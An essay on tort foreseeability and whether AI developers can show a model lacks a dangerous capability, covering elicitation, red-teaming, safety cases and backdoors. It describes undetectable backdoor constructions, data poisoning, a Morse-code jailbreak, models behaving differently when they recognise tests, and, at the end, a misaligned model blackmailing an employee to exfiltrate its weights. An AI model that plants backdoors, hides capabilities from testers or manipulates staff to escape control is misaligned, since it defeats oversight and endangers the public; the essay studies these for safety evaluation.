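# Can an AI developer show that a general-purpose model is not foreseeably capable of a harm?

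## What foreseeability means in law and what capability means in a model

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts such models with narrow ones, which might drive a car or diagnose a disease but not both. A general-purpose model learns from data that includes much of the text on the internet, and the same model can then write software, help with scientific research or deal with a company's customers. It can also help people do harm, and no developer can list in advance everything it might help with. Several developers therefore test their models for dangerous abilities before release. Whether those tests give a developer a defence when harm follows depends on the legal idea of foreseeable harm and the engineering idea of a model's capability, which developed separately.

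In a case adapted from *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), a company releases a powerful model without looking carefully at how people might misuse it. Within months a criminal uses the model to write a sophisticated computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and the worm does millions of dollars of damage. Van der Merwe and colleagues think it plausible that the company is liable under existing law. A second version of the case is otherwise the same, but before release the company's staff spent weeks trying to get a working worm out of the model, never got one, and kept the records. When the victims sue, the company replies that its tests showed the model could not do this, and that nobody could reasonably have expected it to.

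Developers already tell courts that they could not have foreseen a harm. In November 2025 OpenAI answered a suit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had told its chatbot, ChatGPT, about his suicidal thoughts. The filing, which Futurism quotes, attributes the death in part to his "unforeseeable use" of the product. It also says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). A widow has sued the company over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University (Martin, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, 2026). In a suit over the same shooting, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). By September 2026 the company faced more than 50 consumer-harm and wrongful-death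 suits (Dupré, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, 2026). The reported pleas in the Raine and Florida cases concern what the user would do, whereas the company in the worm case makes a claim about the model.

### Where foreseeability enters a negligence claim

The worm's victims would probably sue in negligence, the branch of civil law that makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. They might have other claims, such as product liability if a court treats the model as a product, but *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) points out that negligence is available whether or not it does. The paper's survey of US doctrine focuses on injuries caused by autonomous AI agents, not on criminals misusing a model, but the elements of negligence are the same for both.

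A plaintiff claiming negligence must prove five elements. First, the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care. Second, the defendant breached that duty by failing to take reasonable care, which for a developer means the precautions a reasonable developer would take against foreseeable risks. Third, the breach in fact caused the harm. Fourth, the breach was also the "proximate" cause, meaning that the harm was not so remote from the risk the defendant created that liability would be unjust or unworkable. Fifth, the plaintiff suffered an injury.

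Causation in fact depends on whether the harm would have happened anyway, not on whether anyone foresaw it. In the worm case, this depends on what the criminal could have done with a search engine and some time. AI researchers call the difference that a model makes "uplift". If there was no uplift, the claim fails at this step, and there is no need to consider what the company expected.

Foreseeability is the legal test of whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position should have anticipated the kind of harm at issue. Courts apply it to duty, breach and proximate cause, in a slightly different form for each.

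Duty is a question of law, so the judge decides it. If the judge finds no duty, the case ends before a jury sees any test report. This is also where states differ most. Arizona, Wisconsin, New Mexico and Kentucky have removed foreseeability from the duty question. They reason that judges often misuse the concept at this stage, and that it depends so heavily on the facts that juries should deal with it later. Most states have kept foreseeability in. Abungu relies here on a 2011 review of every US jurisdiction by the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, who found courts split almost evenly between those that consider the foreseeability of the harm, of harm to this plaintiff, or of the risk, and those that refer to "foreseeability" without specifying what must be foreseeable. Cardi also found that most courts examine the particular plaintiff's injury or risk. Others ask whether the conduct created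 a class of risk that includes the injury, and a handful ask only whether it created some general range of harm. Abungu favors something close to that last approach for AI agents. With identical tests and an identical worm, the case against the worm company could be dismissed in one state and go to trial in another. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect similar variation, and compare it to states' uneven treatment of gun manufacturers after mass shootings.

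Breach normally goes to the jury. Jurors consider how likely an injury looked to a reasonable person in the defendant's position, how severe it might be, and what precautions were available. Greater danger requires more care. Jurors need not find that the defendant could have foreseen the exact injury. Cardi gives the example, which Abungu repeats, of two friends who drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox, and the other kills two teenagers in a parked car. They were equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers. The jury judges the defendant by what the defendant knew or should have known at the time, without hindsight. A developer that should have known of a danger therefore cannot defend itself by saying it never looked. Most of the argument over the worm company's test records would be about breach.

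Proximate cause is for the jury as well, but here courts look more closely at what actually happened. They usually ask whether the injury was of the same general kind as the risk that made the conduct careless. According to Abungu, a plaintiff can lose because the type of injury was unforeseeable, because it came about through an unexpected chain of events, or because the victim was outside the foreseeable zone of risk. In the cases cited for the last two grounds, however, the courts sided with the plaintiffs and held the harms foreseeable. In one, a collision sent a railway engine around a circular track until it struck a passenger in a second crash. In the other, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while workers were removing the taxi.

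A criminal's misuse of the model complicates this stage. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend is to treat a third party's misuse as an intervening cause that relieves the defendant of liability only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. They add that nobody yet knows how courts will decide what a developer of general-purpose models could not have foreseen, because there is little if any case law on such companies.

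### The kind of harm and the course it took

The best-known American case on foreseeability is *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co* (1928). Guards on the Long Island Railroad dislodged a man's parcel while helping him board a moving train. The parcel, about fifteen inches long and wrapped in newspaper, was full of fireworks. They exploded and knocked over some scales at the other end of the platform, which struck Helen Palsgraf. The Court of Appeals of New York dismissed her claim. Chief Judge Cardozo reasoned that the guard might have wronged the man whose parcel he endangered, but not Palsgraf, who was standing far away, since nothing about the parcel gave notice of danger to her: "The risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed."

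*Palsgraf* is thus mainly about who was foreseeably at risk. Cardozo added that a defendant need not foresee exactly how an accident would happen, provided that the possibility of an accident was plain. Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large and that liability should be limited under proximate cause. The states' disagreement over where foreseeability belongs goes back to these two opinions. The phrase "reasonably to be perceived" is awkward for a developer because, unlike a railway guard who cannot unwrap passengers' parcels, a developer can examine its own model for months before anyone uses it. The risks a reasonable developer should perceive presumably include any that reasonable testing would have revealed.

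Appeal judges in London worked out the rule about kinds of harm more fully. Their decisions do not bind American courts, but the judges reasoned in the same terms. *Polemis* (1921), an English decision, had made a careless person liable for every direct consequence, foreseeable or not. A falling board had struck a spark in a ship's hold and ignited petrol vapour, and the charterers had to pay for the whole ship although nobody could have anticipated the spark. The Privy Council rejected that rule in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), known as *Wagon Mound (No. 1)*, an appeal from New South Wales. Furnace oil had spilled into a bay, spread to a dock and burned. The trial judge had found that the defendant could not reasonably have known that such oil would burn on water. The Privy Council held that a careless defendant is liable only for the kinds of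 damage that a reasonable person ought to have foreseen, which here did not include fire. The oil had also fouled the dock's slipways, but that small injury could not make the defendant liable for a large injury of a different kind. Lawyers still quote Viscount Simonds's line "After the event even a fool is wise" as a warning against hindsight.

Two years later, in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords had to decide what counts as a "kind" of damage. Post Office workmen in Edinburgh had left an open manhole unattended under a canvas tent, surrounded by lit paraffin lamps. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took one of the lamps to explore. It fell into the hole, and the escaping paraffin vaporised and exploded. The younger boy fell in and was severely burned. Experts agreed that nobody would have expected the explosion, and the Scottish courts had dismissed the claim for that reason.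 The Lords allowed the appeal because burns were a foreseeable result of children playing with a paraffin lamp, even if they came about through an unforeseeable explosion. Lord Reid said it was no defence that a known source of danger had behaved unpredictably.

*Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963), which the England and Wales Court of Appeal decided nine months after *Hughes*, shows that *Hughes* is not a simple rule in favour of victims. A factory kept a bath of molten cyanide salt at 800 degrees Celsius under loose asbestos cement covers. British and American factories had used covers of this type for over twenty years. A workman knocked a cover into the bath. Nobody was alarmed, and two men stepped closer to see where it had gone. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned a man who had come in with a message. The injured man's counsel argued that burns from splashing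 were foreseeable and that this was only a bigger splash. The court found the employer not liable because the eruption came from a chemical change in the cover that nobody then knew about, and was different in kind from a splash. Lord Pearce, who had called the Edinburgh explosion in *Hughes* "but a variant of the foreseeable", did not regard the eruption as a variant of splashing.

Both victims suffered burns from a hot substance that people knew could burn. If the court in *Doughty* had described the harm as "burns from liquid escaping the bath", the messenger would probably have won. If the Lords had described the harm in *Hughes* as "injury by exploding paraffin vapour", the boy would have lost, as he did in the courts below. One can reconcile the cases by saying that the lamp was a known danger and the cover was not, and the judges in *Doughty* said something like that. But the outcomes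 depended largely on how the courts described the harm, and no rule determines how general that description should be.

The parties could have the same dispute over how to describe the harm from the worm. Described broadly, somebody used a model to commit a computer crime. More narrowly, somebody used it to write code that spreads by itself and damages machines. More narrowly still, an amateur obtained this particular worm, aimed at this particular flaw, by splitting the job into dozens of innocent-looking requests. Abungu expects plaintiffs to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to focus on the chain of events. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that foreseeability is a pliable concept and that courts sometimes label an injury unforeseeable because holding the defendant liable for it seems unfair.

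How broadly the harm is described also determines how strong the company's test evidence is. Weeks of failed attempts to produce a worm are direct evidence about whether anyone should have expected a worm. They are much weaker evidence about computer crime in general, because that involves many abilities and the company tested only one.

### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

The other half of the company's reply depends on what "could" means. A model's capability is what people can get it to do by some practicable means, which is usually more than it does by default. A model that answers every question in English may be able to write good Welsh, and nobody would find that out by reading its English answers. Developers cannot look up a model's abilities in a design document either, because they train the model rather than write in each ability. Abungu notes that some abilities appear suddenly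 as models grow larger. So a developer learns what a model can do largely by trying it.

Elicitation is the effort to draw out the best performance a model can give. Testers reword the request, add worked examples, supply tools, allow more computation or more attempts, or train the model further on the task. Suppose the company's staff ask once for a computer worm and receive code that crashes. If they let the same model run the code, read the error message and try again fifty times, they may receive code that works. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out and what the model can do with better elicitation. If a developer reports the first result as the model's limit, that reported limit depends as much on the developer's effort as on the model.

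A safeguard is a measure that stops a capable model from giving harmful help. A developer may train the model to refuse certain requests or run a filter that blocks dangerous questions and answers. A filter changes what reaches the user without removing the model's underlying ability. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, such as a forbidden request presented as a scene in a novel. It uses an ability the model already had.

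Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model cause or assist harm. It overlaps with elicitation, but a red team acts as an attacker and often has to get past safeguards as well as obtain the harmful result. If the team gets the model to write a computer worm, it has shown both that the model can write one and that the safeguards can fail. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, the safeguards may have held, or the team may have needed more time.

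A developer that wants to rely on such results can present them in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Besides listing test scores, the developer has to explain why they support that conclusion, for instance by arguing that the model lacks an ability the harm requires. The conclusion holds only for the stated use, so a safety case for a model behind the company's own filters does not cover a copy that outsiders can download and retrain.

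### Cannot, will not, could not have been expected

The worm company's reply contains claims that need different evidence. The claim that the model cannot write such a worm is about capability. Before release, the company can defend that claim only as strongly as its elicitation supports. After the harm, it can no longer defend the claim unless it disputes that the criminal got the worm from the model. Otherwise, it can say only that its tests had given it good reason to believe the model could not write one.

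A claim that the model *will not* produce a harmful output describes its behaviour with the safeguards on. The claim may be true for nearly every user but false for one who finds a jailbreak. A developer who resorts to it is also no longer arguing that the model lacks the ability, because there would be little point in guarding an ability the model does not have. In court, the claim belongs under breach, where the jury would ask whether the safeguards were reasonable precautions.

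Foreseeability depends on what people had reason to think at the time. Experiments after the accident in *Doughty* showed that any cover like the one over the bath would erupt once immersed at above 500 degrees. The capability was present for twenty years, but the harm was unforeseeable because nobody had reason to suspect it. Conversely, a harm can be foreseeable even when a developer's tests find nothing, if a reasonable developer would have known how little those tests could rule out.

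## The view that absence of a capability cannot be shown

People who hold that nobody can show a capability to be absent start from the difference between a successful test and a failed one. A tester who gets a working computer worm out of a model has shown that the model can write one, while a tester who fails has shown only that this attempt failed.

The difference follows from the definition of a capability as what people can get a model to do by some practicable means. To show that a capability is absent, a tester would have to rule out every such means, but a test programme covers only some. The worm company's staff tested for weeks, and their best result is a lower bound on what the model can do. Further testing can raise that bound, but it cannot establish an upper bound.

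People also keep inventing prompting techniques and building tools to connect to a model after testing ends, even if the model itself does not change. If a company tests in January, a criminal in September can use methods published since then that the tests did not cover. The word "practicable" means the company need not exclude a method that takes more effort than writing the worm by hand, but the company still cannot know which methods will be practicable next year.

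### What three hundred failures rule out

Suppose the staff make 300 independent attempts of the same kind and all of them fail. Let p be the chance that any one attempt succeeds. The chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. If p were 1%, that chance would be about 4.9%, and it would be lower for any higher p, so statisticians put the 95% upper bound on the success rate at about 1%. For n failures, the bound is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is very close to 3/n when n is large.

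If people make a million comparable attempts after release, a success rate of 1% means 10,000 successes. The 1% is only an upper bound, and the true rate may well be zero. But 300 failures in a row are also likely at some rates high enough to matter. If the true rate were one in 10,000, there would be a 97% chance that all 300 attempts failed, and a million attempts would still produce about 100 worms.

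The company would need about three million failures in a row to support a claim of one in a million with the same confidence. At ten minutes of computation each, these attempts would take one machine 57 years, but a large developer could spread them over a thousand machines and finish in three weeks. Testing on this scale could therefore be feasible where a program can both run the attempt and check the result, but not where an expert has to judge each answer or somebody has to carry out a laboratory procedure.

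How alarming these figures are depends on what counts as a comparable use. Most people never ask a model for a worm, so the million must count only attempts to get one. If only a thousand people ever try, once each, the 1% bound allows ten successes.

The formula also holds only if the later attempts resemble the tests. Three hundred rewordings of one request are not independent attempts, because whatever makes one fail will probably make the others fail too. Criminals also don't pick their methods at random. Somebody who finds a method that works half the time will use it again and may publish it, and three million failures with other methods are no evidence about that one. Even a test that large would cover only the kinds of attempts the testers thought of.

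### Behaviour that no test can find

Cryptographers have shown that someone can build a model with hidden behaviour that no feasible amount of testing will reveal, a stronger result than cases where testers made too few attempts or the wrong kind. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier, a program that sorts loan applications into approvals and refusals. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on new applications, but the firm may have planted a backdoor. This would let anyone with a secret key flip the decision on any application by changing a few insignificant details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so the firm could sell approvals.

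One of their theorems concerns a tester who can submit inputs and see the outputs but cannot look inside the model. The theorem holds if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they do, though much of modern cryptography depends on it. If they do, then for every training procedure there is a backdoor that no such tester can detect with a realistic amount of computation.

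The construction uses digital signatures. The trainer adds a component that reads one part of each input as a message and another part as a signature on it. If the signature is valid, the component produces whatever output the trainer wants. Otherwise the original model answers. Nobody can forge a valid signature without the trainer's key, so nobody without the key can find even one input on which the doctored model and the original differ. This is true even if the tester reads the model's full description, though the tester might then notice the signature checker. Retraining may not help either, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to build a network that stays unchanged under further training by gradient descent, the standard method.

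Their other main theorem is that even a tester who has the model's structure, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the training data cannot efficiently tell the backdoored model from a clean one. The result covers a much narrower class of models, small networks trained by a method called random Fourier features, which fixes one layer of the network at random and trains only the layer after it. The dishonest trainer follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, and encryption designed to withstand quantum computers depends on similar assumptions. Goldwasser and colleagues call their backdoor construction a proof of concept, because developers normally train the whole network after the random start, and nobody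 had shown that the backdoor would survive that.

Under these assumptions, nobody can devise a test that certifies every model, whoever made it, as free of hidden behaviour. This supports the view that absence cannot be shown, but it does little to help the worm's victims. In the theorems, the trainer plants the backdoor. The worm company trained its own model and would know if it had planted one. Using such a backdoor also requires a key, whereas Goldwasser and colleagues note that anyone can potentially exploit the weaknesses that arise naturally in classifiers. If a model learned to write worms from its training text, no key protects that ability, and a tester could in principle have drawn it out by the same means as a criminal. The theorems therefore give no reason to think that ordinary unknown capabilities cannot be discovered.

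A stranger could plant a backdoor in an honest developer's model by slipping poisoned examples into the training data, but this route is weaker. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that reach a model only through the labels on poisoned examples, which mark whether each input is a trigger. A training procedure that installs a trigger condition from such examples has learned the condition, so a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and learn it too. In experiments on four language models, the success of attack and defence rose together when the condition was easy enough to learn. When it was cryptographically hard to learn, the attacker could not install it and the defender could not recover it.

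A developer defending a model before release needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor. Kaneko leaves open how hard these are to get, and a test team that has found nothing has none. Two other results reduce the problem but do not remove it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without ever detecting it, depending on properties of the correct answers to the task. It is not obvious that open-ended work such as writing code has these properties. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) treats attacks that have to work for a randomly chosen trigger. With limited computing power, defending against these attacks is easier than learning, but it is impossible for families of functions rich enough to support obfuscation, which is scrambling a program so thoroughly that nobody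 can work out what it contains.

### Who holds the view, and what they want from it

In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic harms from the most expensive AI models, argued that it required developers to certify that a model lacked harmful capabilities, which they said nobody could do. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) called such certification "virtually impossible". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) quotes the Caltech researchers and agrees with them on this point, although it accuses the bill's opponents of exaggerating its demands. Developers find it hard to discover everything a large model can do, and good practice for doing so is still developing.

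Industry groups made the same objection more broadly. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) quoted eight Californian members of Congress who thought it "difficult if not impossible to certify certain outcomes". The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* complained that developers would have to guarantee, before training began, that nobody could misuse their models. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, wrote that auditors had no standardised measures of AI safety. It also expected lawyers to respond by listing every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates less informative.

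Some of these objections are about what users will do with a model, not what the model can do. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* calls it "an impossible task" to imagine every harm that any user of any app built on a model might do. Its example, taken from the policy writer Dean Ball, is an attacker who writes all his own malicious code and asks a chatbot only for a professional-sounding email, which he then uses to steal passwords at a wastewater plant. Everyone knows that the chatbot can write emails, but the developer cannot know what this one is for. OpenAI made a similar argument about the user in the Raine and Florida cases. A company that argues this way has conceded that its model could do what the user asked.

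Democrats on the House Science Committee raised an objection that does concern capability. They told the speaker of California's Assembly that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations needed to carry out the bill were "significantly underdeveloped", and they preferred federal rules on the physical tools for making weapons. Most of these opponents concluded that a law should not require a demonstration that nobody can give, and should deal with the people who misuse models.

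Safety researchers have accepted much the same premise for a different purpose, which was to set research priorities. More than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025, including government testers and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who spoke for themselves. The resulting *Singapore Consensus* (2025) describes current tests as "not yet sufficient to rule out" any particular harmful capability or behaviour. Participants kept that sentence word for word when they revised the document in 2026. They added that the worst behaviour testers find is typically a lower bound on the worst a model might do, and that established methods cannot give high confidence about the worst case.

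The *Singapore Consensus* cites a model that reliably gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after release. This was a gap in the safeguards, since a model that refuses in English but answers in Morse code has the knowledge either way. The example is good evidence that testers miss problems, but not that they had missed a capability.

The words "not yet" also make the researchers' claim weaker than the one in the industry letters. The researchers asked for better elicitation and for efficient ways to infer that a model has rare or suppressed capabilities, which suggests they did not think the task hopeless. They left policy out of the document, so they took no position there on who should pay when a test misses something.

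Someone still has to bear that risk. If no developer can show that a capability is absent, one could conclude, as the bill's opponents did, that requiring developers to show it is unfair. One could equally conclude that the developer should bear the risk, because it decides whether to release the model and earns money from it, while the worm's victims had no say. Ordinary negligence law neither requires a developer to prove a model safe nor makes a careful developer pay for whatever its tests missed. To put all the remaining risk on developers, a state would need strict liability, under which a defendant pays for the harm however careful it was.

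A developer that has made the opponents' argument to lawmakers, that nobody can rule out dangerous capabilities, will also have trouble convincing a jury that such a capability was unforeseeable.

### Failure on easier tasks

The best reply to the view is that the calculation with 300 failures assumes a small, fixed chance of success on each attempt, and skill does not usually work that way. Suppose a beginner at chess loses 300 games in a row to a grandmaster. Under the formula, the beginner could still have a 1% chance of winning the next game. Anyone who has watched the beginner repeatedly leave the queen undefended will put the chance far lower, because winning requires easier things that the beginner consistently fails to do.

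Much the same may be true of worms. A worm's author might have to find a flaw in the target software, write code that exploits it, and make the code copy itself to new machines without crashing. If testers point out a flaw in a small practice program and the model still cannot write code that exploits it, even with good tools and many tries, it is very unlikely to manage the whole job against real software. Among failed attempts, code that is nearly right should worry a tester much more than code that makes no sense, although both count as failures in the formula.

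As a rough calculation, suppose the model fails all 300 attempts at each of three necessary steps. Its success rate at each step is then below about 1%. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing all three is at most about 1% × 1% × 1%, or one in a million. Establishing this bound takes 900 attempts, where the original method needed three million. The confidence is about 86% rather than 95%, because any of the three bounds might be wrong.

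The weak point of this reply is its assumption that the steps are independent. A prompting trick or extra training that gets a model through one step may well get it through the others, and if the model passes either all the steps or none, the bound goes back to about 1%. The reply therefore depends on knowledge of how the task and the model work, which the developer has to defend separately.

The criminal must also need the model for that step. Someone who can already write or buy the exploit needs the model only for the rest, and there may be a way to make a worm that the testers never considered. Tasks that are easy for people can be hard for a model, and vice versa, so the developer needs evidence that this model could not do the harder task while failing the easier one. The model's score on the easier task is also only a lower bound on its ability. Some recent models can recognise that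 they are being tested and behave differently when they do, so a low score may understate what they can do.

These objections weaken the reply but don't defeat it. Easier tasks are often safe to run and easy to repeat, so a developer can try many forms of elicitation on them. If results stay near zero whatever the testers try, that is far better evidence than the same number of failed attempts at a complete worm. A developer can get this evidence only if the model fails the easier tasks. Once the model starts passing them, the developer has to find another necessary step at which it fails, or go back to counting failed attempts at a complete worm.

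## The view that a reasonable showing is possible

People who think a developer can show that its model lacks a dangerous capability usually accept that no test proves the capability absent, but they argue that nobody is entitled to such proof. A careful defendant can win a negligence case even if its beliefs turn out to be false, as the employer in *Doughty* did. Engineers do not ask for proof of a negative either. Regulators have to decide whether an airliner may carry passengers even though nobody can prove that it will never crash.

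Safety cases help engineers make decisions of this kind. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and quotes a definition that requires a case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". How compelling it must be depends on what could go wrong. According to *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a more rigorous style of safety case, not every system needs the highest level of assurance. Aviation regulators use a grid of five levels of severity and five of likelihood, and the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be for them to accept the risk.

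Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) reproduce that grid in *Safety Cases* and propose something similar for AI. Under an early version of SB 1047, developers were to make a "positive safety determination" that excluded hazardous capabilities. Clymer and colleagues found such requirements nebulous and tried to work out what evidence could meet them.

### The inability argument

In their account, a developer has to argue that the chance of its AI systems causing a catastrophe during a fixed period of use is below some acceptable level, such as 0.1%. They compare a developer's possible arguments to reasons for believing that a robber will not steal a diamond. The robber may be in jail or may have given up stealing, or the head of a security firm may vouch for the diamond's safety. The simplest reason is that the robber is an infant who cannot walk. An inability argument is of this last kind: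 the model is too weak to cause the harm in any realistic setting, even if somebody removes every safeguard.

The developer has to defend six claims:

1. A red team has worked out how people, or the model itself, could cause the harm if nothing restricted the model.
2. The team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe test tasks that stand in for steps of the real activity. A model that fails them could not carry out the red team's plans.
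3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, meaning further training on those tasks.
4. The fine-tuning would have brought out the ability if the model had it.
5. The model will go on failing throughout the period of use, whatever it learns and whatever people add to it.
6. The red team is good enough, compared with the people who will use the model, at thinking of ways to cause harm.

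The company in the earlier worm example spent weeks asking its model for a worm, which does not establish any of these. Fine-tuning would have given it much better evidence. In fine-tuning, testers solve the proxy tasks themselves and train the model on records of their solutions. If the model still cannot do the tasks, a badly worded request is probably not the reason. Clymer and colleagues called this the gold standard at the time. They put less weight on a model's failure after reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its successes but does not directly teach it to look for them.

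Fine-tuning can also give misleading results. The examples may be too few or too similar, the training may go wrong, or the model may be able to do the task by a method the human testers did not demonstrate. Clymer and colleagues say that researchers do not yet understand well when the method works, so the fourth claim needs evidence of its own. A developer might, for example, check that the same procedure brings out abilities the model is already known to have.

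The argument's sixth claim requires only a reasonable standard. Clymer and colleagues concede that red teams "will inevitably miss threat vectors", so they ask whether the team is "sufficiently competitive" with the likely criminals. Judging this requires some idea of who the criminals are, what resources they have and how badly they want to succeed.

They think this kind of evidence could be strong but doubt that it will last, because an AI system able to automate half of the mental work in a large economy would probably also have some of the dangerous capabilities.

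### From a cyber risk to a test score

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out how the argument would apply to cyberattacks. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body now called the AI Security Institute. Their template is an outline for developers to fill in, and the results it contains are hypothetical. According to the AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, it spells out what people already argue implicitly whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe.

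The template starts with the claim that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer breaks this into narrower claims, or replaces it with claims that are easier to check, until test results can settle them. Each step needs a reason to think it leaves out nothing important, and Goemans and colleagues state these reasons as separate claims that a critic can challenge.

The developer begins with risk models, each of which specifies an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technically minded person with no real security training, such as a data analyst, has $1,000 and several weeks. This person uses the AI model to find and exploit software flaws in critical infrastructure, such as the power supply. The developer needs to test only the risk models that require the least sophisticated abilities. It then argues that an AI model that cannot help with those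 is unlikely to help with harder ones.

A developer uses a risk model to identify which capabilities matter. Goemans and colleagues rank attackers in seven tiers, from a complete novice to a well-resourced state, and count help as uplift only if it raises an attacker to a higher tier. In the example, the AI model must not make the analyst as effective as someone with one to three years of professional security experience. The model could give that much help by finding flaws or by exploiting them, so the developer has to test both abilities.

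Since nobody can try this on a real power station, the developer uses capture-the-flag exercises as proxy tasks. The model passes an exercise if it breaks into a practice system and retrieves a hidden string of characters. To decide what score would be worrying, the developer ideally has people from different tiers attempt the same exercises with only a search engine. Without this comparison, a score of 30% could mean that the model is useless to a criminal or that it is better than most professionals.

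The developer then chooses evaluation settings. The model may work alone, work with a person who gives it hints, or help volunteers, in which case testers compare the volunteers' results with those of people working without the model. Goemans and colleagues want developers to use more than one setting when the risk model requires it. For example, an attacker with some technical skill could build the model into an automated agent that does better than the attacker would by chatting with the model.

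The developer reaches a test result only at the bottom of the argument, for instance that the model, working with a human helper, did not outscore the professionals with one to three years of experience at finding flaws. For that result to support the claim about cyber risk, the developer has to show that the testers drew out the model's full ability, that the settings covered the ways a criminal would use it, that the exercises and pass marks reflect real attacks, and that the risk models were the right ones to test.

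The template's standard for testers' effort is close to the legal one. Goemans and colleagues say that elicitation falls short if it is worse than the "reasonably foreseeable elicitation capabilities" of the attacker in the risk model. A developer worried about data analysts can therefore do less elicitation than one worried about foreign intelligence services. This makes the claim much easier to defend than one about every possible means of elicitation, but a developer could easily set the standard too low, because skilled people publish their tools and an amateur who downloads one benefits from an expert's elicitation. If thousands of programmers will experiment with a model, an amateur's foreseeable abilities include much of what those programmers are likely to share.

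A developer cannot design a proxy task for a kind of cyberattack that nobody has imagined, so the template relies on watching for such attacks after release and withdrawing the model if one appears. This part of the case therefore no longer rests on the model's inability. Goemans and colleagues point out that harm may come faster than the developer can react, that commercial pressure discourages shutdowns, and that nobody can effectively withdraw a model that outsiders have already copied. Withdrawing the model would also not stop a worm that is already spreading.

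Goemans and colleagues also list what they left out. They did not think a complete safety case for an advanced model was feasible in 2024, and theirs covers only one kind of risk. They do not say how much risk is acceptable. They raise defeaters, specific doubts that would invalidate a step in the argument if true, but mostly leave developers to answer them. Their definition of uplift covers attackers becoming more skilled, but not the same attackers striking more often or AI systems attacking on their own. They treat claims as either true or false, with no degrees of confidence.

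### The safety margin

A developer can allow for imperfect tests by setting its limit well below the level at which the model would become dangerous. The gap has to cover capabilities the testers failed to elicit and improvements other people make later. Goemans and colleagues recommend cautious thresholds for these reasons. They also mention attackers who have better training data than the testers, such as a state with a private collection of software flaws.

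Suppose, using invented numbers, that experts judge a model to be dangerous once it can solve 50% of a set of exploit-writing exercises. With the best elicitation the developer can manage, including fine-tuning, its model solves 10%. The developer allows for that figure to double to 20% before the next round of tests. This is still less than half the danger level, so the developer concludes that the model lacks the capability.

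The conclusion would hold despite a fairly large mistake, because the score would have to rise fivefold, from 10%, to reach 50%. Chance variation in the score reduces that margin. If the model solved 20 of 200 exercises, its true success rate on such exercises could plausibly be 15%, and doubling that gives 30%, still below 50%. If the model had scored 30%, doubling would give 60%, and the developer could not make the argument even though the model had failed most of the exercises.

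The doubling is the weakest part of this calculation. A developer could support it by checking how much its earlier models' scores rose after release, as outsiders found better methods. But scores may not rise gradually. If the model fails most exercises because it cannot keep track of its earlier attempts, a simple tool that keeps notes might raise its score from 10% to 60% at once. So a developer should find out why the model fails as well as how often. Clymer and colleagues also describe the margin as the gap in difficulty between the hardest task a model can do and the dangerous one.

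Companies already use early limits of this sort. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that several members have tiered thresholds, so that they add precautions well before a model reaches a level they would consider intolerable. The AI Security Institute says that confidence in an inability argument should fall as scores approach the threshold, because small errors in the tests or in the threshold itself then matter more.

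### Tests that need people

Developers can run capture-the-flag exercises thousands of times with no human involved, but they cannot test this way for a harm that depends on how people react. In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) consider a model used inside a company that has acquired goals its developers did not intend. The model might persuade, bribe or blackmail an employee into copying its weights to an outside server. The paper adapts the inability argument to show that a model could not do this even if it tried.

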